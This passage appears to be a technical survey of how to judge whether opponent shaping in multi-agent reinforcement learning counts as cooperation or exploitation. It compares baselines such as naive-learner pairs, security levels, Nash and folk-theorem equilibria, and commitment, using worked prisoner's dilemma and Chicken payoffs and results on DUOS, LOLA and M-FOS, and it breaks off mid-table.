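# When Shaping Another Agent's Learning Counts as Cooperation or Exploitation: Baselines and Welfare Criteria

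## What a verdict on shaping compares

In opponent shaping, one learning agent (the shaper) chooses its actions partly to influence what another (the learner) learns, and therefore how the learner will behave later. Most research on opponent shaping comes from multi-agent reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which several programs improve by trial and error in a shared environment. The games and much of the vocabulary come from game theory.

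Shaping can lead a learner out of a conflict that hurts both sides, but it can also enrich the shaper at the learner's expense. Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, an essay on one such technique, describes it as a way both to induce cooperation and to extort others. Researchers call some shaping cooperative and some exploitative. Either label depends on comparing what happened with some other situation, and on a measure of which is better. Changing the comparison or the measure can reverse the verdict even when both agents act exactly as before.

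### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

The standard test case is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. If one defects and the other cooperates, the defector gets the temptation payoff, 5, and the cooperator gets the sucker's payoff, 0. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* gives these as the most common values in the literature, and every example calculation below uses them.

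| Payoffs (shaper, learner) | Learner cooperates | Learner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Shaper cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Shaper defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player scores higher by defecting whatever the other player does, getting 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium of a single round, meaning the only pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing strategy alone. Yet both players would get 3 instead of 1 if they both cooperated. This would be a Pareto improvement, a change that makes someone better off and no one worse off.

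When the same players meet repeatedly, each can respond to the other's earlier moves. The best-known strategy of this kind, tit-for-tat, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* that unconditional mutual defection and mutual tit-for-tat are both Nash equilibria of the infinitely repeated game, although both players do strictly better under tit-for-tat.

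The choice of payoffs can affect how players behave. Many sets of numbers satisfy the definition of the game, which requires only that the payoffs rank, from highest to lowest, as temptation, mutual cooperation, mutual defection, and the sucker's payoff. Most definitions also require steady cooperation to yield more than taking turns at defecting, as it does here (3 per round instead of 2.5). *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* describes experiments by Anatol Rapoport and Al Chammah in which people played seven variants with different payoffs, and cooperation ranged from 26.8% to 77.4%.

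### Naive learners and shapers

A naive learner improves its own payoff while treating the other player as a fixed part of the environment. After each match (a run of rounds), it works out which small change in its strategy would raise its payoff against the strategy that the other player has just used. It then takes a small step in that direction. In symbols:

φ′ = φ + α · ∇V_L(φ, π)

Here φ is the set of numbers that define the learner's strategy, φ′ is the same set after the update, and π is the other player's current strategy. V_L is the learner's expected payoff when the two strategies are played against each other. The gradient ∇V_L gives the direction in which that payoff rises fastest when only φ changes, and α sets the step size. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule for the naive learner in its experiments.

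As a simple example of the rule, suppose the learner's whole strategy is a single number q, the probability that it cooperates in any given round, and α is 0.1. Against a player that always defects, the learner earns 1 − q per round, so the slope is −1 and every update lowers q by 0.1. Against tit-for-tat, which cooperates as often as the learner does, the learner earns 1 + 3q − q² per round over a long match. The slope is 3 − 2q, which is positive for every q between 0 and 1, so every update raises q. A learner that starts at q = 0 plays its first five matches against tit-for-tat with q at roughly 0, 0.30, 0.54, 0.73 and 0.89, and the next update takes it to full cooperation.

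The naive learner accounts for how tit-for-tat repays cooperation within a match, but it ignores the possibility that the other player will change strategy between matches, and that its own updates might be the reason. A shaper plans for this kind of influence. It weighs a strategy's immediate payoff against the payoff the strategy will bring later through the learner's next updates, and it may accept less now in order to face a more accommodating partner later.

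Lee and colleagues saw this happen with DUOS, a program that has learned a rule for updating its own strategy. DUOS played a naive learner in 50 matches of 20 rounds each. At first, both players cooperated in about half of the rounds. By the last match, the learner cooperated in 92.9% of them and DUOS in 16.4%. When the researchers repeated the matches with DUOS's final strategy fixed from the start, the learner ended up cooperating in only 14.1% of rounds. The learner's high rate of cooperation therefore depended on how DUOS changed its play over the matches.

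*Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) defines shaping as acting to manipulate the other player's learning dynamics, a definition that covers both helping and harming that player. Meulemans and colleagues describe the shaper's goal as its own advantage, but they also note earlier findings that adding one such agent to a group of naive learners often improves results for everyone. Shaping with a selfish motive can therefore count as either cooperation or exploitation.

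### The shaped outcome and the baseline

The shaped outcome is the pair of average payoffs, (u_S, u_L), that the shaper and the learner receive when shaping takes place. The baseline, (b_S, b_L), is the pair of payoffs that the shaped outcome is compared with. The changes in payoff are u_S − b_S for the shaper and u_L − b_L for the learner, and a criterion is the rule that turns those changes into a verdict.

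Take the learner that tit-for-tat has just brought to full cooperation, and let the shaper now defect in every round. The learner's q slides from 1 down to 0 in steps of 0.1, which takes eleven matches, and over that stretch the learner cooperates in half the rounds. In those rounds the shaper gets 5 and the learner 0. In the other half each gets 1. The shaped outcome is

u_S = ½ · 5 + ½ · 1 = 3

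u_L = ½ · 0 + ½ · 1 = 0.5

If the baseline is mutual defection, (b_S, b_L) is (1, 1). Relative to that baseline, the shaper gains 2 and the learner loses 0.5, so total welfare, the sum of the players' payoffs, rises from 2 to 3.5. The change is not a Pareto improvement, because the learner is worse off. It is still unclear whether the shaper exploited the learner or rescued the pair from a worse result with a modest loss to the learner.

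A program built to raise its own payoff can end up with less than plain defection would guarantee. The Cooperative AI Foundation essay explains a similar result by noting that the learner's updates are too small to reach the best reply at once, so the shaper gains in the meantime.

The learner's loss in the example holds in any prisoner's dilemma, because the sucker's payoff is by definition below the payoff for mutual defection. The gain in total welfare, however, depends on the particular payoffs. With payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and −1, which also make a prisoner's dilemma, the same behaviour yields a total of 3.5, less than the 4 from mutual defection.

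### The four choices behind a verdict

Whether shaping counts as cooperation or exploitation depends on the baseline, the criterion, whose payoffs count, and the period over which they are averaged. Changing just one of these can change the verdict.

Measured from mutual cooperation, (3, 3), the outcome (3, 0.5) leaves the shaper's payoff unchanged, lowers the learner's by 2.5 and reduces the total from 6 to 3.5, so it no longer looks like a rescue. The choice of baseline also matters in real experiments, though the differences are smaller. DUOS's naive learner averaged 0.90 over all 50 matches, 0.10 below the payoff for mutual defection. The same learner averaged about 1.15 against DUOS's final strategy held fixed, so measured from that baseline it lost about 0.25.

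In the worked example, total welfare and the Pareto test give opposite verdicts from the same baseline. Welfare criteria differ in which losses one player's gain can offset. The shaper's gain of 2 outweighs the learner's loss of 0.5 in a sum, but the shaping fails the Pareto test because that test rules out a loss to any player.

A verdict on shaping also depends on whose payoffs count, a choice that rankings often leave unstated. In Lee and colleagues' tournament, a method's score is its own average reward. DUOS came first in the prisoner's dilemma despite earning less than its opponent in six of its eight pairings, because the score counts neither the margin over the opponent nor the opponent's welfare. By contrast, *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) mentions the sum of all agents' rewards as one measure of social welfare. Even a sum over both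 players can be too narrow. If two firms learn to keep their prices high, for example, they are cooperating with each other at the expense of their customers, whose losses the sum leaves out.

The period over which payoffs are averaged can matter as much as any of these. In the worked example, the learner's loss of 0.5 covers only the eleven matches in which the shaper defects. In the five matches of tit-for-tat before them, both players averaged about 2.13. Over all sixteen matches, the learner averages 1.01 and the shaper 2.73. Against a baseline of (1, 1), the full sixteen matches are a Pareto improvement, though the learner barely gains. The last eleven matches alone are not, because the learner falls below the baseline.

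DUOS's results also depend on the period measured. It averaged 3.96 per round over the 50 matches and 4.39 in the last. Each round of one-sided cooperation opens a gap of 5 between the players, so the gap between their average payoffs is five times the gap between their cooperation rates. The learner therefore averaged about 0.56 in the last match, well below its 0.90 for the whole run. Someone interested in where the relationship is heading would look at the last match. Discounting instead gives earlier rounds more weight. With the factor of 0.96 that Lee and colleagues use in training, a payoff 25 rounds ahead counts for about 36% of a payoff now.

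### "Exploit" and "cooperate" without a baseline

Papers on shaping often use "cooperation" and "exploitation" without saying what they are comparing. This is confusing partly because "cooperate" names both a move in the game and a judgement on the result. The learner in the worked example cooperates in half the rounds and earns less as a result. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained a new agent against a partner that adapts during play, and wrote that the new agent forces this partner into "unfair cooperation". Here "cooperation" describes the partner's moves, and only "unfair" is a judgement. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, apply the labels to whole groups of games, calling some settings exploitative and others cooperative.

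The word "exploit" is no more precise. Lee and colleagues conclude that DUOS exploits a naive learner. Their tournament also matched that learner with M-FOS, a 2022 shaping method, and with LOLA-OM, a version of the first shaping algorithm, LOLA. The average payoffs per round were as follows.

| Shaper | u_S | u_L | Total | Learner's change from mutual defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUOS | 3.96 | 0.90 | 4.86 | −0.10 |
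| M-FOS | 3.88 | 1.08 | 4.96 | +0.08 |
| LOLA-OM | 2.90 | 2.60 | 5.50 | +1.60 |

All three shapers earned more than the learner, and all three totals are more than double the 2 that mutual defection would bring. If exploitation means leaving the learner below its mutual-defection payoff, DUOS qualifies and M-FOS narrowly does not. The two are almost indistinguishable if exploitation means taking much the larger share. In the original tests of M-FOS, reported in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022), the naive learner did fall slightly below its mutual-defection payoff, averaging −2.14 where mutual defection pays −2, while the shaper averaged −0.51. The two experiments used games with different payoffs.

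The Cooperative AI Foundation essay calls a score below −2 surprising, implicitly treating mutual defection as the natural baseline. Foerster and colleagues describe LOLA as a way to exploit a naive learner, but in their results that learner earned more against LOLA than against another naive learner.

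## The baseline of two ordinary learners

Researchers usually judge a shaper by rerunning the game with a second naive learner in its place. They use the average payoffs of the two naive learners as the baseline and attribute any difference from it to the shaper.

Foerster and colleagues made this comparison when they introduced LOLA. Their prisoner's dilemma gives each player −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. Over 50 training runs, pairs of naive learners ended with an average of −1.98, which is almost complete mutual defection. Pairs of LOLA agents ended at −1.06 and mostly played tit-for-tat. This surprised the people running the experiment, according to *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of researchers' first-hand accounts.

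To see how LOLA affects a naive partner, Foerster and colleagues also matched one LOLA agent with one naive learner, because comparing a LOLA pair with a naive pair changes both players at once. The LOLA agent averaged −1.28 and the naive learner −1.54, while each member of a naive pair averaged −1.99. Relative to that baseline, the LOLA agent gained 0.71 and its partner gained 0.45.

### Building the baseline

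To build the baseline, a researcher gives two naive learners their starting policies and step sizes, then has them play a set number of matches, updating both at the same time after each one. The researcher then averages the payoffs over some or all of the matches and over many runs with different starting policies.

The one-number learner from the earlier example cooperates with probability q in every round. If the other player cooperates with probability p, the learner earns 1 + 4p − q − pq per round. The slope in q is −(1 + p), which is always negative, so two such learners cooperate less after each match. If they start at q = 0.5 with a step size of 0.1, they stop cooperating by the fifth match. Their payoffs per round fall from 2.25 in the first match to 1 in the fifth, and stay there.

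| Starting q | Step sizes | Average over 10 matches | Average over 50 matches | Last match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 for both | 1.30 | 1.06 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.1 for both | 1.79 | 1.16 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 for both | 1.56 | 1.11 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 and 0.05 | 1.76 and 1.17 | 1.15 and 1.03 | 1 |

All four pairs end in mutual defection, so a baseline based on final payoffs is 1 for every pair. Whole-run averages are higher because they include the early matches, and they fall as the run gets longer. Suppose a shaped learner averages 1.2 over ten matches. That average is 0.2 above the final payoff of a naive pair, but 0.1 below the ten-match average of the pair in the first row. Comparing a whole-run average with a final payoff would make the shaping look better for the learner than it was.

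The last row shows that one naive learner can do worse than another even when neither is trying to influence the other. The slower learner keeps cooperating after the faster one has stopped, and from the fourth match to the ninth it earns less than it would from mutual defection.

Papers differ in when they measure payoffs. Foerster and colleagues report payoffs at the end of training. Garcia Segura and colleagues, who build the same baseline out of language models, score each pair over 100 further games after training. Lee and colleagues average over all 50 matches, including the early ones, when the players are still learning.

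### Where naive learners end up

Learners that remember the previous round do not always end in mutual defection. The outcome depends on the other player's reciprocity, r, which is the probability that the player cooperates after its partner cooperated minus the probability that it cooperates after its partner defected. Reciprocity is 1 for tit-for-tat and 0 for a player that ignores the past.

Suppose that over a long match the learner cooperates in a share x of rounds and the other player in a share y. A small increase in x costs the learner something directly, but it also raises y by r times as much. With the payoffs used here, the learner's payoff changes at the rate

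r(4 − x) − (1 + y)

If both players cooperate half the time, this is positive when r is above about 0.43 and negative when r is below it. Two learners that both start well above the threshold will therefore teach each other to cooperate, while two that start well below it will end up defecting. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) derives the same kind of threshold for a simpler version of the dilemma, in which a player who cooperates loses c and the other player gains b. In that version, cooperating benefits a player when r exceeds c/b.

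Small differences in starting policies can determine whether two players with the same learning rule cooperate or one exploits the other. Fujimoto and Kaneko (2019), in *Emergence of Exploitation as Symmetry Breaking in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, simulated two such players in a game with payoffs of 5, 3.25, 1 and 0. They fixed three of the four starting probabilities and varied only player 2's initial probability of forgiving a defection. At 0.1, the players ended in mutual cooperation. At 0.25, player 1 settled into exploiting player 2. At 0.65 the players cooperated again, and at 0.7 player 2 exploited player 1.

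The usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 also allow these lopsided results. Fujimoto and Kaneko's equations give one stable end point where player 1 cooperates in 35% of rounds and player 2 in 65%. Player 1 then earns about 3.02 per round and player 2 about 1.52, and neither can do better by cooperating more or less often. An unequal division therefore doesn't prove shaping, since two naive learners can reach one without it.

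Learning rates also affect the outcome. Wolfe and Plotkin simulated a population of 2,500 learners, each of which updated its strategy against all the others. When every learner had a rate of 0.2, the population ended in unconditional defection. When the rates varied between 0.01 and 0.39, with the same average, it settled on a forgiving form of tit-for-tat and earned close to the highest possible payoff. The slow learners kept their initial reciprocity long enough to make cooperation worthwhile for the rest. A single pair of learners may behave differently from this large population.

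Calling a learner "ordinary" does not specify its algorithm. A Q-learner keeps a running estimate of the long-run payoff of each move in each situation and usually picks the move with the higher estimate. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque et al., 2023) proves that such learners can move from constant defection to cooperation if their initial estimates are optimistic enough and they learn in small steps with little random exploration. In the paper's simulations, the players never learned to cooperate when the exploration rate was 0.2. The proof also assumes that both players share one table of estimates. With the payoffs used here, it requires a discount factor above (5 − 3)/(3 − 1) = 1, so it does not apply to learners that discount the future.

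The number of rounds between updates can also affect the baseline. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) reports simulations of Q-learners in the Stag Hunt, a game in which mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria. Pairs that started from defection moved to cooperation sooner when they updated on smaller batches of experience, because their estimates were noisier. A baseline measured over a short run could therefore show defection for one batch size and cooperation for another.

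Most pairs in the prisoner's dilemma, though, still end up defecting. McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021), in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, started pairs of selfish learners from 100,000 random combinations of strategies. Each learner tried small random changes and kept those that raised its own payoff. About 6% of the pairs ended in mutual cooperation and the overwhelming majority in mutual defection. Pairs that began with both players always defecting never moved away from mutual defection.

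### DUOS against a naive learner

DUOS, which Lee and colleagues presented in November 2026, adjusts its policy after every match. The policy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. A neural network takes DUOS's record of the match as input and calculates how much to raise or lower each probability. The network has no access to the other player's policy, payoffs or learning rule. The researchers trained it to earn as much as possible over runs of up to 100 matches, mostly against naive learners and copies of itself. DUOS starts each run with a random policy, so it has to do all its shaping within the run.

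The tests against a naive learner used five separately trained versions of DUOS, with 128 runs each. The naive learner took larger learning steps than any used in DUOS's training. Even so, by the last match the naive learner cooperated in more than nine rounds in ten, while DUOS cooperated in about one in six. This gave DUOS a higher payoff than mutual cooperation would.

Two copies of DUOS behave very differently. Both cooperated in 93.4% of rounds over the whole run, and in 99.8% by the end. This is partly because of how they were trained. Only DUOS's own payoff counted against a naive learner, but when two copies played each other, each was credited with the average of the two payoffs, so neither could gain by taking advantage of the other. Their cooperation therefore does not show that self-interest alone would have led them to cooperate.

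Lee and colleagues report the naive pair's payoff only on a relative scale, where 0 is the lowest score that any method earned against its own copy and 1 is DUOS's score. The naive pair scores 0.031. Two players always average at least 1 between them, and DUOS pairs averaged about 2.93, so the naive learners must have earned at least 1.06 each. A version of M-FOS trained for self-play earned 2.988, which scores 1.028 on the same scale and suggests that the naive learners earned roughly 1.1 each. The table shows average payoffs per round over all 50 matches.

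| Pairing | First player | Second player | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUOS and a naive learner | 3.96 | 0.90 | 4.86 |
| DUOS's final policy, held fixed, and a naive learner | 1.42 | 1.15 | 2.57 |
| Two naive learners (estimate) | 1.1 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| Two copies of DUOS | 2.93 | 2.93 | 5.86 |

Compared with the naive pair, DUOS gained almost 2.9 per round, while its partner lost about 0.2. The total more than doubled, and all of the increase went to DUOS. The naive learner would have been better off with another naive learner, even though the two would mostly have defected.

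Whether the baseline is mutual defection or a naive pair can matter in close cases. The learner's 1.08 against M-FOS is slightly better than mutual defection, but it is too close to the naive pair's roughly 1.1 to tell whether the learner gained or lost relative to that pair.

### Freezing the shaper's policy

A comparison with a naive pair shows how much difference DUOS made, but not how. DUOS may have led the learner into cooperation step by step, or it may simply have arrived at a policy, such as tit-for-tat, against which any learner would choose to cooperate.

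Lee and colleagues replayed the run with DUOS's final policy fixed from the first match, and the result supports the first explanation. The learner started with the same policy as in the original run but ended up cooperating in only 14.1% of rounds, and DUOS earned 1.37 in the last match instead of 4.39.

A policy can make its partner cooperate more without helping the partner. With all five versions of DUOS, the learner earned less against the changing policy than against the fixed one, because DUOS responded to most of the extra cooperation by defecting.

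The 1.15 that the learner earned against the fixed policy is also a poor estimate of what it would have earned without shaping, which makes it a weak baseline for judging whether the learner gained. DUOS developed its final policy for a partner that already cooperated almost all the time, and a player would have little reason to use that policy against a newcomer. Freezing a different policy could give a very different figure. For instance, a naive learner facing a player that cooperated in half the rounds, regardless of what the learner did, would learn to defect every time and earn 1 + 4 · 0.5 = 3 per round. DUOS would look much more harmful against a baseline of 3. The frozen-policy test is still good evidence about what caused the learner's behaviour.

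### A low bar

In games where naive learners do badly, a shaper can take most of the gains and still leave its partner better off than the baseline. In Lee and colleagues' tournament, for example, their adaptation of POLA, a refinement of LOLA, earned 3.75 per round against a naive learner, which earned 1.26. The learner would have earned about 0.15 less against another naive learner, so by this baseline it benefits from being shaped.

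Of the eight other methods the naive learner faced in that tournament, six left it clearly better off than another naive learner would have, M-FOS left it about level, and only DUOS left it clearly worse off. Some of those six treated the learner well. It earned 2.60 against LOLA-OM, and 1.93 against Reciprocator, a method that rewards its partner's past help and earned 1.08 itself. But payoffs of 1.26 and 2.60 both pass this test, so it does little to separate cooperation from exploitation. Failing it is more informative than passing it, since a shaper has to do real damage to leave its partner worse off than a learner in a pair that mostly defects.

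In an extreme case from McAvoy and colleagues' results, two selfish learners that start by always defecting keep defecting in every run, so any influence that gets them to cooperate even occasionally, without leaving either one worse off, looks like an improvement. The baseline would be harder to beat in games where naive learners usually cooperate.

### Averages that match no run

A different problem arises when naive pairs reach different outcomes from run to run. In Chicken, each player chooses whether to swerve or go straight. In Lee and colleagues' version, both get 3 if both swerve and 0 if neither does. If only one swerves, that player gets 1 and the other gets 4. McAvoy and colleagues, who call this the snowdrift game, found that two selfish learners often end up with one giving way to the other in every round. Which one gives way depends on their starting strategies and on chance.

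If half the runs end each way, each player averages 2.5, although every run ends with one player on 4 and the other on 1. Now suppose a shaper always goes straight and the learner learns to swerve, which gives the learner 1. In half the runs the learner would have ended up with 1 anyway and loses nothing, and in the other half it would have ended up with 4 and loses 3. Its average loss is 1.5, but it doesn't lose that amount in any run.

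Averages also hide a difference in Foerster and colleagues' results for matching pennies, where one player's gain is always the other's loss. Pairs of naive learners and pairs of LOLA agents both averaged 0 per round, but the standard deviation was 0.37 for the naive pairs and only 0.02 for the LOLA pairs.

Reporting the whole spread of payoffs would help, and so would matching the runs. A researcher can start the learner from the same policy in the shaped run and the naive run and compare the two, as Lee and colleagues did in their frozen-policy test. This shows the learner's loss in each run before any averaging. The researcher still has to choose a starting policy for the replacement player, and Fujimoto and Kaneko's simulations suggest that this choice can determine the result.

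### The case for using it anyway

The best argument for the naive-pair baseline is that it is the only common baseline based on what would have happened without shaping. An equilibrium payoff or a guaranteed minimum follows from the rules of the game, whether or not these learners would have reached it. For example, mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but only about 6% of McAvoy and colleagues' pairs reached it. Blaming a shaper for not producing mutual cooperation would mean blaming it for an outcome the learner would probably have missed anyway.

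Without a control pair, a researcher can also mistake ordinary learning for shaping. Lee and colleagues included two control pairs, with no shaper, when they checked their copy of Reciprocator in Coin Game, where players collect coins and lose 2 points when the other player takes one of theirs. They measured how reliably a naive learner stuck to its own coins, and set a passing score of 0.52. The learner averaged 0.617 alongside Reciprocator, but one control pair also passed, with 0.531, so the researchers judged the check uninformative.

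The argument assumes that, without the shaper, the learner would realistically have met another naive learner. This is true by design in an experiment, but elsewhere the learner might have met a different shaper, a fixed strategy or nobody at all. In Lee and colleagues' tournament, the naive learner's average payoff ranged from 0.90 with DUOS to 2.60 with LOLA-OM. It earned 1.26 with POLA, which is a small gain over the naive-learner baseline but would be a loss of 1.34 per round if the alternative had been LOLA-OM.

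## Nash equilibrium and guaranteed payoffs as baselines

A researcher can also take a baseline from the payoff table alone, without a control run or any assumption about how the players learn. The usual choices are the payoff a player can guarantee itself and the payoff it gets in a Nash equilibrium. Both equal 1 in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, so a researcher can use mutual defection as the reference point without specifying which of the two it represents. The two differ in many other games, including the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

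### The security level

A player's security level is the highest average payoff it can guarantee itself whatever the other player does. For the learner,

v_L = max_σ min_a u_L(a, σ)

Here σ is a mixed strategy of the learner, meaning a probability for each of its moves, and a is a move by the other player. The formula takes the worst case for each strategy, then selects the strategy whose worst case is best.

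In the prisoner's dilemma, a learner that cooperates with probability q earns 5 − 2q if the other player cooperates and 1 − q if the other player defects. The second payoff is always lower, so the worst case is 1 − q, which is highest at q = 0. The learner's security level is therefore 1, which it guarantees by always defecting.

In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails, and the learner wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. If the learner shows heads with probability h, its expected payoff is 2h − 1 against heads and 1 − 2h against tails. One of these is negative unless h is ½, when both are 0. The learner's security level is therefore 0, and it can guarantee this only by choosing heads or tails at random with equal probability.

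Leonardos and Melolidakis (2018), in *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games*, object that this calculation is too pessimistic. A selfish opponent will minimize a player's payoff if one player's gain is always the other's loss, but in other games it often has no reason to. In those games the security level is a poor forecast of what a player will earn, though it can still serve as a minimum.

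### Maximin and minimax

The security level is also known as the maximin payoff. The minimax payoff reverses the order of the calculation. It is the lowest payoff to which the other player can hold the learner when the learner replies as well as it can:

w_L = min_τ max_b u_L(τ, b)

where τ is the other player's mixed strategy and b is the learner's reply. Maximin can never exceed minimax, because whatever the learner can guarantee, nobody can push it below. With two players who may both randomise, the two are equal. John von Neumann proved this in 1928, and Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, shows how to calculate the value with a linear program, a standard problem that computers solve quickly.

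Without randomness, the two can differ widely. In matching pennies, a learner restricted to a predictable choice can guarantee only −1, since the other player may show the opposite side, but it can always earn +1 by matching a predictable opponent. This matters for judging shaping because many learning programs choose their moves by a fixed rule. A shaper that works out the rule can win every round, so such a learner can guarantee only −1, even though the game's security level is 0.

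With three or more players, the payoff a player can guarantee itself can also be lower than its minimax payoff. Suppose three players each pick heads or tails, and the third loses 1 if both of the others pick the same side as it does. The third player can limit its average loss to 0.5 by tossing a coin. If the others toss separate coins, they both match it only a quarter of the time, and they can do no better by choosing independently, so its minimax payoff is −0.25. If they secretly share one coin, they both match it half the time and hold it to −0.5. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, note this possibility and rule it out by convention. A researcher judging two shapers that act together on one learner would have to decide whether to do the same.

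The minimax payoff is also much harder to calculate in three-player games. *The Myth of the Folk Theorem* (Borgs, Chayes and colleagues, 2007) proved that even approximating it closely is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large game.

### Several equilibria in one game

A player's Nash payoff is never below its security level, since a player earning less could switch to the strategy that guarantees that level. A Nash baseline is therefore at least as demanding for the shaper to meet as a security-level baseline. But a game may have several equilibria with very different payoffs.

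A single round of Chicken has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one player goes straight and the other swerves, which pays them 4 and 1 under the payoffs given earlier. In the third, each player swerves with probability one half and averages 2, and neither can gain by changing its odds. Each player's security level is 1, which it can guarantee by always swerving.

Suppose a shaper goes straight in three quarters of the rounds and the learner comes to swerve every time. The shaper averages 3.75 and the learner 1.5. Using each of the three equilibria as the baseline leads to the following verdicts.

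| Equilibrium used as baseline | Baseline payoffs (shaper, learner) | Shaper's change | Learner's change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaper straight, learner swerves | 4, 1 | −0.25 | +0.50 |
| Each swerves half the time | 2, 2 | +1.75 | −0.50 |
| Learner straight, shaper swerves | 1, 4 | +2.75 | −2.50 |

The shaper looks generous relative to the first baseline, because it gives up a quarter of a point and the learner gains half a point. Relative to the last, it has taken most of what the learner would have had. The payoff table does not determine which of the three baselines to use. A researcher could choose the equilibrium that treats the players alike, but that choice would rest on a judgement about fairness.

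### The folk theorem

Repetition adds many more equilibria. In Fudenberg and Maskin's version of the folk theorem, if the players of an infinitely repeated game care enough about the future, a Nash equilibrium can give them any pair of average payoffs they can produce, as long as each gets more than its minimax payoff.

In the proof, the players follow a schedule of moves that produces the chosen average payoffs. If one departs from it, the other holds that player to its minimax payoff forever. A patient player will not give up a stream of higher payoffs for a one-time gain, so neither departs.

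In the prisoner's dilemma, the punishment is to defect in every round. Suppose the agreed schedule has the learner always cooperating, while the shaper cooperates in 40% of the rounds, picked by a random signal that both can see. The averages are

u_S = 0.4 · 3 + 0.6 · 5 = 4.2

u_L = 0.4 · 3 + 0.6 · 0 = 1.2

The learner gains the most immediately by defecting in a round where the shaper cooperates, because it gets 5 instead of 3. Afterwards it would average 1 per round instead of 1.2. The immediate gain of 2 outweighs the later loss of 0.2 per round unless the discount factor is at least 10/11, or about 0.91. Lee and colleagues trained DUOS with a factor of 0.96, which is high enough. Under the same punishment, mutual cooperation needs a factor of only 0.5, because a defector then loses 2 in every later round.

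Both (4.2, 1.2) and (3, 3) are therefore equilibrium payoffs of the same repeated game. So is nearly every other feasible pair above (1, 1), and the learner's payoff can lie anywhere from just above 1 to just below 4⅓. If a shaper brings about (4.2, 1.2), the shaper gains 3.2 and the learner gains 0.2 relative to the one-shot Nash baseline of (1, 1), which is a Pareto improvement. Relative to mutual cooperation in the repeated game, (3, 3), the learner loses 1.8. Because the outcome is itself an equilibrium, a researcher could also report no departure from Nash play.

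Stricter definitions of equilibrium do not narrow the range enough to help. One objection to the proof is that a threat to punish forever may not be credible, because punishing might hurt the punisher too. Fudenberg and Maskin showed that in two-player games the range stays the same even if every punishment must be worth carrying out when the time comes. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (2025) considers equilibria that are robust to changes in how much the players discount the future. The set of payoffs shrinks but remains large when players can see each other's moves.

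The range collapses if both players know which round is the last. They have no reason to cooperate in that round, so they have none in the round before, and so on back to the start. In the prisoner's dilemma, this leaves only constant defection and a baseline of 1 for each player. But according to Fudenberg and Maskin, a small chance that a player is irrational in the right way can restore roughly the whole range in a long game of fixed length.

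The result also depends on which strategies the players can use. The DUOS matches lasted 20 rounds, but the players' policies responded only to the previous round, so they could not count rounds and defect only in the last one. Two tit-for-tat players would therefore still be in equilibrium among policies of this kind, and each would earn 3. If policies can count rounds, the Nash baseline for the same 20 rounds is 1.

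### When one player commits

The simplest way to influence a learner is to adopt one fixed strategy, possibly a randomised one, and let the learner adapt to it. Game theorists call this commitment, and they assume that the learner, called the follower, chooses its best reply to the leader's strategy. Commitment is a special case of shaping, because many shapers keep changing their play, but its effect on the follower is easy to calculate.

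Von Stengel and Zamir (2004) proved in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* that in two-player games the leader does at least as well as when both players choose at once. Except in games with certain payoff ties, the leader's payoff is no lower than in any Nash equilibrium. Von Stengel and Zamir (2010) report in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* that most of these conclusions fail with three or more players.

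The follower has no such guarantee. Von Stengel and Zamir's 2004 report includes a game with three moves for each player in which the follower ends up better or worse off than in the Nash equilibrium, depending on one adjustable payoff. Leonardos and Melolidakis, who cite the example, worked out when the follower can end up worse off in games with two moves each.

Their result covers games without ties of this kind. The follower can fall below every Nash payoff only if all of the following hold:

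- The leader has a move that is always worse for it than its other move.
- Some mixture of the leader's moves makes the follower indifferent between its replies, and with one of those replies the mixture pays the leader at least its Nash payoff.
- The follower's security level is below its Nash payoff.

Conitzer discusses a game that meets all three conditions.

| Payoffs (leader, follower) | Follower plays left | Follower plays right |
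|---|---|---|
| Leader plays up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Leader plays down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Up always pays the leader 1 more than down. Knowing this, the follower plays left, and the only Nash equilibrium pays 1 to each. Suppose instead that the leader commits to playing up and down with equal probability. The follower now earns 0.5 from either reply. If the leader shifts slightly towards down, right becomes the better reply, and the payoffs come as close as the leader likes to

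u_S = ½ · 3 + ½ · 2 = 2.5

u_L = ½ · 0 + ½ · 1 = 0.5

The leader has gained 1.5 and the follower has lost half of its Nash payoff. The follower's remaining payoff of 0.5 equals its security level, so it has lost nothing by that baseline.

The same pair of payoffs can also be a gain for the follower. Leonardos and Melolidakis give this example.

| Payoffs (leader, follower) | Follower plays left | Follower plays right |
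|---|---|---|
| Leader plays up | 2, 2 | −1, 1 |
| Leader plays down | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

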